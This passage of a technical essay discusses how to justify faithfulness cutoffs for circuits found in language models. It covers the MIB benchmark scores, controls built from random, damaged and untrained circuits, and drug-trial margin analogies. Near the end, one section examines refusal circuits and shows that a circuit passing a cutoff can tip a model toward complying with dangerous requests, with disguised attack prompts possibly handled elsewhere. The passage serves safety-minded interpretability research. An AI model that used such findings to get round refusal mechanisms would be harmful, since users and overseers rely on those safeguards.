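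The rule also requires a tolerance, α, which Mahale doesn't derive from the consequences of being wrong. If engineers planned to monitor whichever layers the claim identified, a tolerance of 20% would allow up to one in five defensible analyses to point them to the wrong layers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they are monitoring for. Mahale's standards are also slightly inconsistent. The plan treated disagreement in more than 20% of pairs as a sign of instability, but a claim with an 80% share, which passes at the loosest tolerance, would differ in at least 32% of pairs.

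Researchers could apply the same approach to a recovery cutoff by reporting the share of defensible specifications in which the circuit passes. A circuit that reaches 70% recovery under nearly all specifications is better supported than one that reaches it only under a single favourable one.

### Scoring circuits at every size

Size is an especially awkward choice, because a researcher can usually raise recovery by adding more edges. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a size in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. They fix the prompts, the corrupted versions and the metric, which is the logit difference. Each method then supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(k) is the recovery of a circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the benchmark calculates two scores:

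CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the recovery curve, so higher is better. It suits a researcher looking for the parts of a model that help it perform a task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 100% recovery, so 0 is best. It suits a researcher who wants to explain everything the model does on the task, including parts that make it perform worse.

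Comparisons between methods therefore no longer depend on an arbitrary circuit size, and a method can't win by performing well at just one. The fixed prompts and corruptions also prevent researchers from choosing favourable ones. Random circuits provide a reference point. On Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2 small, they had a CMD of 0.75, while the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03.

But an area can't replace a cutoff for an individual circuit. A CMD of 0.03 could mean that recovery was 3 points away from 100% at every size. It could also mean that every circuit with less than 3% of the edges recovered nothing and every larger one was perfect. The difference matters because people can hope to understand only small circuits, and these barely affect the score. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for about 1% of the area, while those with more than half account for 50%.

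The area and the cutoff can also favour different models. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the standard model needed four times as many edges as the robust one to reach 90%, but had the larger area under its recovery curve, 0.87 against 0.60. The paper treats the area and the edge count as two estimands: how well partial circuits do across all sizes, and how large a circuit must be to meet a particular standard.

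The scores also have no natural pass mark. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance what the best and worst possible values would be for a real model. Recovery can exceed 100%, so CPR can't be read as a percentage. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline CPR of 5.6 for the language model Gemma-2 on Wang and colleagues' task, which means the circuits exaggerated the model's preference more than fivefold on average. The CMD for the same model and task was only 0.07. The two scores can differ this much because the benchmark builds different circuits for each. For CPR it favours edges that help the model give the right answer, and for CMD it favours edges with a large effect in either direction.

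The best method therefore depends on the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB in which one team did especially well on CMD and another had the strongest CPR results. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), CMD also penalizes a method for correctly identifying edges that work against the right answer, because including them in its circuits lowers recovery. Even so, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD alone to compare methods on MIB.

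MIB is most useful for choosing a method to find circuits. To claim that a particular circuit is faithful, a researcher still has to choose its size, state how they tested it and justify a cutoff.

### A claim that a cutoff can apply to

The claim should also include the patching method. The recovery test described earlier patches the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that the clean information can then travel onwards through edges outside the circuit, so the circuit's score may include work it doesn't do. A stricter test runs the clean sentence and gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, so that only the circuit carries the clean information.

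A complete claim could take this form, with the researcher filling in the words in italics:

> In *this model*, on *these prompts*, *this circuit* recovers at least *X%* of the gap in *this metric* between the clean prompts and *these corrupted prompts*, when *these nodes or edges* take *these replacement values* and recovery is *averaged in this way*.

For the circuit of Wang and colleagues, everything except the number might read:

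> In GPT-2 small, the listed edges at the listed word positions recover at least X% of the gap in logit difference between clean sentences and the same sentences with the two names swapped. The test uses 1,000 clean sentences, half of which mention the right name first. Every other edge takes its value from the swapped sentence. Recovery is the average restored effect divided by the average gap.

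## Showing that a wrong explanation would fail

Once everything in the claim except the pass threshold is fixed, a researcher can measure how wrong circuits score on the same test. If wrong circuits often recover 70% of the gap, a score of 70% is poor evidence for any particular circuit. The test would lack what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one.

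Suppose a fifth of the circuits a researcher tests are right, and a right circuit has a 90% chance of reaching the cutoff. If only 5% of wrong circuits also reach it, 82% of the circuits that pass are right. That share falls to 27% if 60% of wrong circuits reach the cutoff.

The corrupted run in a recovery test acts like a placebo group, which most non-inferiority trials lack. If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the researcher can see that the test is useless. But the corrupted run only shows what happens with no circuit. A wrong circuit still carries some of the clean information, and a search may have selected it because it scores well. Researchers therefore also need to test explanations they know are wrong.

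### Random circuits of equal size

The easiest wrong explanation to produce is a random set of connections the same size as the proposed circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 word-copying circuits with 100 random sets, and every circuit beat all 100. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to remove connections from GPT-2 small until a compact circuit was left. On a faithfulness scale from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for a perfect match, the circuit for choosing the pronoun that follows "Dave is a really great friend, isn't" scored 0.997. Random circuits of equal size scored 0.00 on that behaviour and on six others.

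These results show that not just any few hundred connections would work. They establish little else, because random circuits perform extremely badly. If a behaviour depends on 50 connections, a random circuit that keeps 90% of the model's connections will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A candidate circuit with most of the right connections and several wrong ones could easily outperform a random one.

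*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned such comparisons into formal statistical tests. The researcher draws 100 random circuits and uses them to test whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of the circuits that could have been drawn. The circuits of Wang and colleagues and of Hanna and colleagues passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the full model's connections, but both failed all three of the paper's stricter tests.

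How researchers draw random circuits also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* picked connections without requiring them to join up, and many of those connections may have led nowhere. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths between the model's input and output, which gives the circuits a fairer chance of performing well.

Khadka's experiment shows how a high score can come from an earlier step in the search. Before the program started, a quick approximate method ranked the model's roughly 32,000 connections and kept the top 3,000. Khadka reports that any sufficiently large subset of those 3,000 reached the faithfulness target, so reaching it was little evidence of how well the program chose connections. A harder test compares each of the program's circuits with the same number of connections from the top of the quick method's ranking. The program's circuits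 were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours.

Khadka also checked whether the circuits contained the components that earlier researchers had found by hand. The circuit for a simple logic puzzle contained all five, but it had 1,175 connections. In Mahale's study, random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touched every component of GPT-2 small, so a random circuit of that size would probably have contained all five too.

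Many different circuits can also beat random ones on the same task. In the largest model studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on similar words, yet the circuits performed equally well. Beating random circuits therefore can't show that a particular list of connections is the right one.

### Damaged copies of a good circuit

A more demanding control copies a good circuit and replaces some of the copy's connections with others from the same model. The copy stays the same size and keeps part of the mechanism, so it resembles a circuit a researcher might propose by mistake. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, did this for 14 tasks. Their version of Wang and colleagues' circuit has 963 connections, and they made 30 copies at each of six levels of damage, from one connection replaced to 75% replaced.

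They gave every circuit two scores. Faithfulness, F, measures how close the circuit's predicted probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts:

F = −(average KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The minus sign makes a higher F better. The other score, Q, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. Geng and colleagues measured Q on 100 different prompts, running each one three times with replacement values from different sentences. (For Hanna and colleagues' task, Q is instead the share of end years that are later than the start year.)

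The table gives the average Q of the damaged copies on Wang and colleagues' task. The last column gives that average rescaled so that guessing between two names scores 0% and full agreement scores 100%.

| Connections replaced | Agreement with the model (Q) | Agreement above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| 5% | 95% | 89% |
| 10% | 87% | 74% |
| 20% | 66% | 32% |
| 50% | 53% | 6% |
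| 75% | 48% | −5% |

A 70% cutoff on the last column would pass the average copy with a tenth of its connections wrong and reject the average copy with a fifth wrong. This gives the cutoff a concrete meaning. The numbers apply only to this circuit and this measure, but a researcher could make a similar table for recovery on any task.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether F and Q agree about which of two circuits is better. They call a pair misranked if circuit B reproduces more of the model's answers than circuit W but W gets the higher faithfulness score:

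Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

Both circuits in a pair have the same number of connections, so size can't explain the result. The researchers calculated F with three kinds of replacement value but always calculated Q with values from other sentences. These are the results for Wang and colleagues' circuit against its 180 damaged copies:

| Replacement values used for F | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q from choosing the preferred circuit |
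|---|---|---|
| From other sentences | 4.4% | 0.33 points |
| Mean | 33.9% | 6.60 points |
| Zero | 3.9% | 1.52 points |

With mean ablation, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in about a third of the comparisons, and the loss averaged around 20 answers in 300. The loss was only one answer in 300 when ablation used values from other sentences instead.

The 33.9% shows that two common methods often disagree about which circuit is better, but not which method is right. Q is also an ablation score, one that uses values from other sentences, so someone who trusts mean ablation more could argue that Q is wrong when the two disagree.

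A fairer test of faithfulness uses the same replacement method for both scores. Geng and colleagues also compared damaged copies with each other, on four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits. When the replacement values came from other sentences, faithfulness misranked 2,879 of about 50,500 pairs, or 5.7%. Fewer than 1% of pairs (333) involved a loss of five points or more.

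Misranking was more common among circuits found by four automated search methods on those tasks. When both scores used the same replacement method, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points. Faithfulness was therefore better for rejecting badly damaged circuits than for choosing between similar ones. That is more encouraging for setting a pass threshold than for ranking methods, though a circuit close to the threshold could still be wrongly passed or failed.

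Switching metrics doesn't solve the problem. KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse damaged copy higher in 3.8% of comparisons on those four tasks, counting all three kinds of replacement.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to ablation, which makes the input a circuit receives from the rest of the model artificial. One circuit may perform better on this input than another for reasons unrelated to the original mechanism. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones.

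This is good evidence that the artificial input contributes to misranking. It would be stronger if we knew how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking, since with 50 attempts it could succeed by chance. Restoring signals can't replace the faithfulness score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

### Untrained models

Damaged copies test whether a score can detect errors in a circuit. An untrained model tests whether the whole method finds explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. It recommends running the same interpretability method on copies of the network with random weights, and then calculating

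p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

If the real explanation scores higher than all 19 random networks, p is 1/20, or 5%. With fewer than 19, p can't get as low as 5%.

This control repeats the search as well as the final measurement. A search selects the best of many candidates, and the best of many wrong circuits can score far higher than a typical wrong one. Comparing a circuit found after thousands of attempts with a single random circuit therefore unfairly favors the first.

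Recovery is a poor score for this purpose because an untrained model has no real preference for "Mary" over "John". The gap between its clean and corrupted runs is therefore close to zero, which makes the percentages meaningless. The researcher would need a score that stays stable when the gap is small.

### Models and circuits for unrelated tasks

*PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks that solve differential equations from physics. A network with random weights also computes many smooth functions of position and time, so it can seem to contain a physical concept by accident. For each equation, the paper therefore runs the same analysis on five untrained networks and 15 or 18 networks trained on other equations, and counts a finding only if it beats the 95th percentile of their scores. With 20 or 23 networks, that percentile is close to the highest score, so one unusual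 network can move it a lot.

The paper also explains why an easier control, shuffling a concept's values across positions, would be worthless. Shuffling destroys the concept's smoothness, and every concept in the data passed that test easily. A useful control keeps everything that could produce a high score by accident and removes only what the explanation claims to have found.

For a language model, a researcher could take a circuit found for another task and measure its recovery on the sentences about Mary and John. Its components are connected and useful to the model, so it should be harder to beat than a random circuit. However, the two tasks need to be unrelated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites research on GPT-2 Medium in which the circuit for Wang and colleagues' task shared about 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming the colours of objects. A high score from the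 colour circuit might reflect a shared mechanism rather than a weak test.

### Models with a known mechanism

These controls all use wrong explanations. Researchers also need to know that a correct explanation would pass, because a test that every explanation fails can also look demanding. They can check this on models whose mechanisms they built themselves.

Shi and colleagues showed that a wrong explanation would fail their three strict tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and requires the remaining model's performance to be unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a randomly added one.

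| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Wang and colleagues' names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hanna and colleagues' years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled models passed every test, so the tests don't automatically reject correct explanations. This makes the failures of the two best-known circuits informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and a fifth from the circuit for names, without making either much less faithful.

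Unlike a drug trial, which starts by assuming that the drug doesn't work, the equivalence and independence tests start by assuming that the circuit is right. They fail it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a researcher with too little data would pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

Known mechanisms can also expose a bad way of measuring faithfulness. Ten of Geng and colleagues' tasks use small models with a built-in mechanism that reproduces at least 97% of each model's answers. When ablation used values from other sentences, faithfulness misranked the true circuit and its damaged copies in at most 9.3% of pairs. With zero ablation, the rate reached 77.2% in one model and 71.7% in another, where choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score lost an average of 61 points of agreement.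 Yet zero ablation did much better than mean ablation on Wang and colleagues' circuit, so a method's record on built-in mechanisms may not carry over to learned ones.

A built-in mechanism is especially useful when a study finds no difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits found with rare and common words do the same computation, but tests too weak to detect a difference could have produced the same result. To check this, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules. One cue told the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another told it to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the paper's tests detected the difference. This shows that the tests can detect large differences. For smaller ones, the paper calculates that its main comparison has at least an 80% chance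 of detecting an advantage only if the advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the model produces them. The risk is greatest when researchers replace part of the model with something simpler. For example, they may replace one layer of a network with a transcoder, which they train to predict the layer's output using as few active features as possible.

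Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The original model takes a list of numbers and makes each one positive:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The model handles each number separately, and a transcoder trained on varied inputs learns to do the same. Olah then made one input, whose first three numbers were 1 and the rest 0, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that activates on this whole input and produces the whole answer, because training penalises active features and this solution uses one instead of three.

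The original model contains nothing like that feature. On the repeated input, the outputs match, so comparing them would not reveal the error. But the transcoder implies that the second and third outputs depend on the first number, and in the original they don't. An engineer who used the transcoder to predict the effect of changing the first number would get the wrong answer.

A test can detect a memorised feature by comparing how the transcoder's outputs and the original model's outputs respond to small changes in each input. When Olah trained the transcoder to match those responses as well as the outputs, the memorised feature disappeared. This toy example shows that matching outputs isn't enough to establish faithfulness, but it can't show how often transcoders memorise in language models. Olah describes the work as preliminary and has low confidence in it.

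The same gap exists for circuits when researchers also say what each component does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). One circuit determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has nine connections, and one of its neurons is supposed to record which kind of mark opened the string.

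The circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. When the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with mean values, the model still did the task, and when they ablated the circuit, performance collapsed. But neither test checks whether the description of a neuron is right, because the sufficiency test leaves the circuit's neurons unchanged and the necessity test removes them completely.

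Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, does check this. The researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent according to the explanation. Here, that input could be any other program in which the text opens with the same kind of mark. If the neuron records only the kind of mark, the model should still close the text correctly. If the neuron also carries other information the model needs, performance should fall. Gao and colleagues write that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence in their circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing.

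They did test another explanation in a way that it could easily have failed. They claim that a model tracks nested brackets in a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, while stray brackets in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both happened in the full model. A wrong explanation would have been unlikely to predict two such specific mistakes.

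### The lowest defensible cutoff

These controls set a lower limit for the cutoff. Let W be the score that only 5% of wrong explanations exceed, under exactly the same test. Then

cutoff > W

If the cutoff is below W, more than 5% of wrong explanations will pass. Each control gives its own value of W, and the highest one should be used to set the cutoff. Suppose random circuits rarely exceed 5% recovery, circuits for unrelated tasks rarely exceed 30%, and copies with a fifth of their connections replaced rarely exceed 60%. The cutoff must then be above 60%, so 70% could be acceptable. If the damaged copies often reached 75%, a 70% cutoff would be indefensible, even if many published circuits had passed it. A non-inferiority trial of an antibiotic has the same flaw if its margin is wider than the standard drug's whole effect, because an ineffective drug could pass.

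The researcher must also decide which errors make an explanation wrong. A copy of the explanation with one connection replaced will score almost the same as the original, so no sensible cutoff could reject it. Replacing a fifth of the connections may be a serious error for someone who plans to edit those connections, but a minor one for someone who only wants to know which layers are involved.

The scores of correct explanations set an upper limit on the threshold. If correct circuits in models with a known mechanism typically score 95%, a threshold of 98% would reject most of them. If correct explanations score no higher than wrong ones, no threshold can separate the two, and the researcher has to change the test.

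An explanation like the memorising transcoder can match the original perfectly on the repeated input, so raising the cutoff won't exclude it. The researcher has to include inputs on which the competing mechanisms would produce different outputs, such as the same list with only its first number changed.

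## Choosing how much loss is acceptable

A circuit can score better than every wrong explanation and still leave out too much to be useful. Regulators face a similar problem when a new drug works, but less well than the established one. Their limit, M2, is the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. Interpretability researchers also need to set a limit on how much a circuit can leave out, and to justify it.

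### M1 and M2 for a circuit

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs corresponds to M1, the established drug's whole effect. A 70% cutoff lets a circuit lose 30% of that gap, so it sets M2 at 30% of M1. In the earlier example with Mary and John, M1 is 5.0 and M2 is 1.5.

A researcher who knew the largest acceptable loss, L, in the units of the metric could calculate the cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − L / (clean − corrupted)

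If L is 1.5, the cutoff is 25% for a gap of 2.0, 70% for a gap of 5.0, and 90% for a gap of 15.0. A fixed 70% cutoff would allow a loss of 0.6 with the smallest gap and 4.5 with the largest. For the same reason, the EMA objects to justifying a drug's margin purely as a fraction. The cutoff must stay above the scores that wrong explanations reach, even if the formula gives a lower figure.

The analogy is limited because the two losses cause harm differently. Patients who lose part of a drug's benefit are more likely to die or stay ill. Recovery matters only as a sign that someone understands the model, and the full model keeps running as before. The missing 30% causes harm only when someone relies on the explanation and the missing part turns out to matter.

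Recovery can also be high when understanding is poor. For example, a "circuit" containing the whole model recovers 100% but explains nothing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a similar case. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If the set were unlimited, the autoencoder could give every possible activation its own feature. Its reconstructions would then be perfect, but the features would have no structure worth studying.

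In a less extreme case, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran six search methods on Wang and colleagues' task. One method's circuit recovered 89% under patching and 100% when zeros replaced everything outside it. Yet its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues used as the known answer, so that list would give a reader a very different account of how GPT-2 small picks the name.

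*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats matching the model's outputs as necessary for matching its algorithm, but notes that researchers have no unified way to measure how well two algorithms match. EMA's draft recognises a similar difficulty in medicine. Companies can justify a margin by relating it to outcomes that patients care about, but this is harder when the measured outcome is only weakly correlated with those outcomes or nobody knows how strongly. Recovery and understanding are also correlated either weakly or to an unknown degree, so a recovery threshold is similarly hard to justify.

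### When a 30% loss reverses the behaviour

Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request with "No" or "Yes", and the metric is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". The model favours refusing when the difference is above zero and complying when it is below. A circuit with recovery r produces a logit difference of

corrupted + r × (clean − corrupted)

so refusal wins only if

r > −corrupted / (clean − corrupted)

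The table applies this to two models with the same gap of 5.0. The probabilities are calculated as if "No" and "Yes" were the only possible answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit difference | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted logit difference | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Recovery needed for refusal to win | More than 20% | More than 80% |
| Logit difference at 70% recovery | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of refusing, full model | 98% | 73% |
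| Chance of refusing, circuit at 70% recovery | 92% | 38% |

Both circuits lose 1.5 units and pass a 70% cutoff, but Model A's circuit still refuses while Model B's now favours complying. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change near the boundary between two answers can flip the answer, while a larger change elsewhere may not.

Whether Model B's circuit should pass depends on the claim. The circuit restores 3.5 units of the difference, which is good evidence that its components push the model towards refusing, but poor evidence that they are enough to make it refuse. The second claim needs a cutoff above 80%, and probably well above it, because a circuit at 81% would favour refusal by only 0.05.

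Seth and colleagues found that changing the ablation reversed the output of a candidate refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. Their clean prompts were harmful requests and their corrupted prompts were harmless ones. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from the harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the gap. When they set those activations to zero instead, the logit difference fell to −1.55, so the isolated circuit scored compliance above refusal. The recovery formula gives −261% for this result, which a program that rounds negative scores up to zero would report as 0%.

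Zero ablation is a harsh test, and it may have removed ordinary inputs to the circuit that have nothing to do with refusal. The 85% could still be a fair score for the claim that these components carry the information that triggers a refusal. But the circuit contained 256 of the model's 364 components, so removing less than a third of them was enough to reverse the model's answer. An engineer who trusted the 85% and deleted the components outside the circuit would have made the model less safe.

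### Averages and rare failures

The refusal example treats every request alike, but a real circuit works better on some prompts than on others. A mean recovery of 99% can mean full recovery on 99% of prompts and none on the remaining 1%. If the model receives a million dangerous requests, the circuit would then explain nothing about its behavior on 10,000 of them.

When no prompt scores above 100%, a mean recovery of m limits how many prompts can score t or less:

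share of prompts at or below t ≤ (1 − m) / (1 − t)

If no prompt scores above 100%, a circuit can meet the 70% cutoff for mean recovery with zero recovery on up to 30% of prompts, or with recovery of 50% or less on up to 60%. These limits don't hold when some prompts score above 100%. For example, a circuit that scores 200% on half the prompts and 0% on the other half has a mean of 100%.

Failures may also be concentrated where they matter most. A circuit could account for refusals of plainly worded requests but miss the mechanism that handles disguised requests, which are rare in ordinary test data and common in attacks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that an overall score can hide failures on individual inputs, and cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which circuits generalised poorly to examples chosen to break them.

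Requiring 70% recovery on every prompt instead would be unreliable, because recovery on a single prompt is erratic. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that it can fall when a circuit gains edges, even if those edges bring the circuit closer to the model's real algorithm. A partial circuit can match the output on one input by luck and lose the match as it improves. The paper recommends a "pessimistic" version of the score that can't worsen as the circuit grows. A prompt with hardly any gap between its clean and corrupted runs can also produce almost any percentage.

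A more practical rule is to count the prompts on which the circuit does what its user needs. For refusal, the circuit might have to favour refusing on at least 99.9% of the dangerous requests that the full model refuses. Counting prompts avoids dividing by a small gap and prevents large successes from cancelling out failures. Barez and colleagues propose a related measure, behavioural coverage, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's components have an effect of at least a chosen size. Their formula ignores the direction of the effect, so for refusal it would also have to require that the effect favours refusing.

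A researcher can average over ablations as well as prompts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into small parts, only a few of which should matter for any given input. If the split is right, removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. An earlier method tried random combinations, but Bushnaq and colleagues train against combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, because an explanation that survives typical ablations can still fail on a particular one.

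Worst-case tests take more work, and the mean is usually enough for comparing search methods. The tests matter much more to someone who will act on the explanation when a rare prompt arrives.

### Agreement among researchers

Each of these rules still needs a number. Researchers could ask experts to choose it, as the EMA recommends for drug trials when clinical evidence is sparse. They could also follow what others do, which might mean a cutoff of 80%. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), which studies why models that process both sound and text tend to favour the text, analyses the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 0.8. *GKnow* (2026), on gender bias in language models, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of the original performance.

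Both papers use an 80% cutoff to choose a circuit for further study, where a mistake does little harm. *GKnow* also shows that a circuit can meet the cutoff for a task without being the best available explanation of it. One of its circuits, found on a task about gender stereotypes, was more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit found on the pronoun task itself.

Experts who have read the same papers may agree on 70% or 80% because they have seen those numbers before. It would be better to show them how circuits behave, without the scores, and ask which ones they would rely on for a particular job. Researchers could then compare the answers with the scores to see where the answers change. Experts are more likely to have useful opinions about how many missed refusals would be serious than about logit differences.

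EMA says the margin should be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important, because a loss within the margin should be clinically irrelevant. By the same reasoning, if a panel agreed that a 10-point fall in the refusal rate would be serious, the acceptable loss would have to be less than 10 points.

### Converting the loss into training compute

Gao and colleagues offer a unit easier to interpret than a percentage of a gap. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They then replaced the real activations at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the loss, meaning the model's error in predicting the next word.

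The usual score is the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers, with zeroed activations as the baseline. The autoencoder scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activations makes GPT-4's predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore also expressed the loss in terms of training computation. Training a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction would take 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

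Some invented figures show how both numbers can be right. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model and 12.0 with zeroed activations, and that loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. A reconstruction with a given loss then matches a model trained with this share of the original compute:

equivalent compute = (2.0 / loss)^20

| Loss recovered | Resulting loss | Equivalent training compute |
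|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.03% |
| 98% | 2.2 | 15% |
| 99% | 2.1 | 38% |
| 99.9% | 2.01 | 91% |

Language models improve slowly as compute grows, so the last 1% or 2% reduction in loss can take most of the training. A 70% cutoff would accept a loss of 5.0. According to the formula, a model would reach that loss with about a hundred-millionth of the compute, although no such curve is reliable that far from the data.

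The conversion removes the arbitrary baseline and expresses the loss in terms readers can picture. GPT-4 trained with a tenth of the compute would be a noticeably weaker model, so the autoencoder may be missing whatever the other nine-tenths added. But the method requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which OpenAI had and most researchers don't. It also assumes the developers trained all of them with about the same efficiency. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still defines recovered loss as a share of a gap, with zeros, means or random noise as the baseline.

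For a claim about refusal, the bigger problem is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. An autoencoder could match the loss of a model trained with 90% of the compute and still lose the few features that make the model refuse. Someone also has to decide whether 10%, 50% or 90% is enough.

### Tying the number to a use

A cutoff is easiest to defend when it marks the point at which an explanation becomes good enough for a particular job. Barez and colleagues define two measures that could locate this point:

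explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

debugging utility = P(error fixed with the explanation) − P(error fixed without it)

Suppose engineers want to predict which new requests a model will refuse, and would drop a manual check if they could be right 90% of the time. Researchers give them explanations with different levels of recovery and count their correct predictions. With no explanation they are right 75% of the time. The other results, also invented, are:

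| Recovery of the explanation | Correct predictions | Explanation utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 1 point |
| 70% | 79% | 4 points |
| 80% | 86% | 11 points |
| 90% | 92% | 17 points |

The cutoff for this job would be 90% recovery, the lowest level tested at which the engineers meet their target. An explanation with 70% recovery would barely help them. A team that only wants to know which layers to examine first could use the same kind of experiment to justify a much lower cutoff.

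Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and count how often investigators find it with and without the explanation. The advantage is that the researchers know the right answer. Or engineers can use the explanation to repair an error, and check that the model changes as they predicted and in no other way. Bushnaq and colleagues did something close to this when they manually edited the weights that a four-layer language model uses to predict emotions. They describe it as a proof of concept.

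Human studies are slow and expensive, and Barez and colleagues note that the results depend on who takes part. An explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a specialist in the subject the model is asked about. AI agents can now do some of this work in place of people, but an explanation that helps an agent won't necessarily help a person.

### Whether faithful circuits are more useful

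A recovery cutoff can stand in for usefulness only if circuits with higher scores tend to be more useful. The most favourable evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, who paired circuits from automated searches and found that the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse predictor of the model's answers in fewer than a quarter of pairs. But this compares one ablation score with another and does not test whether the circuit helps anyone do a task.

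Seth and colleagues tested circuits on practical tasks, including pruning, which means deleting parts of a model to make it smaller. They used each of ten methods to rank which components of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to keep, removed 30% of the attention heads and other blocks, and measured the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Methods with higher recovery under patching tended to produce pruned models that kept less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings).

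The table shows three methods that find circuits, one (Taylor) that directly estimates how much each component affects the model's error, and random selection. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The model's perplexity was 11 before pruning.

| Method | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 103% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 99% | 156 |
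| EAP-GP | 93% | 56 |
| EAP-IG | 57% | 36 |
| Random | 52% | 340,000 |

The full model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. The EAP-IG model kept 57% of that accuracy, so it got about 43% right, which is worse than a coin toss. Yet it was the best at predicting ordinary text. So even for pruning, the most useful circuit depends on what the pruned model will be used for.

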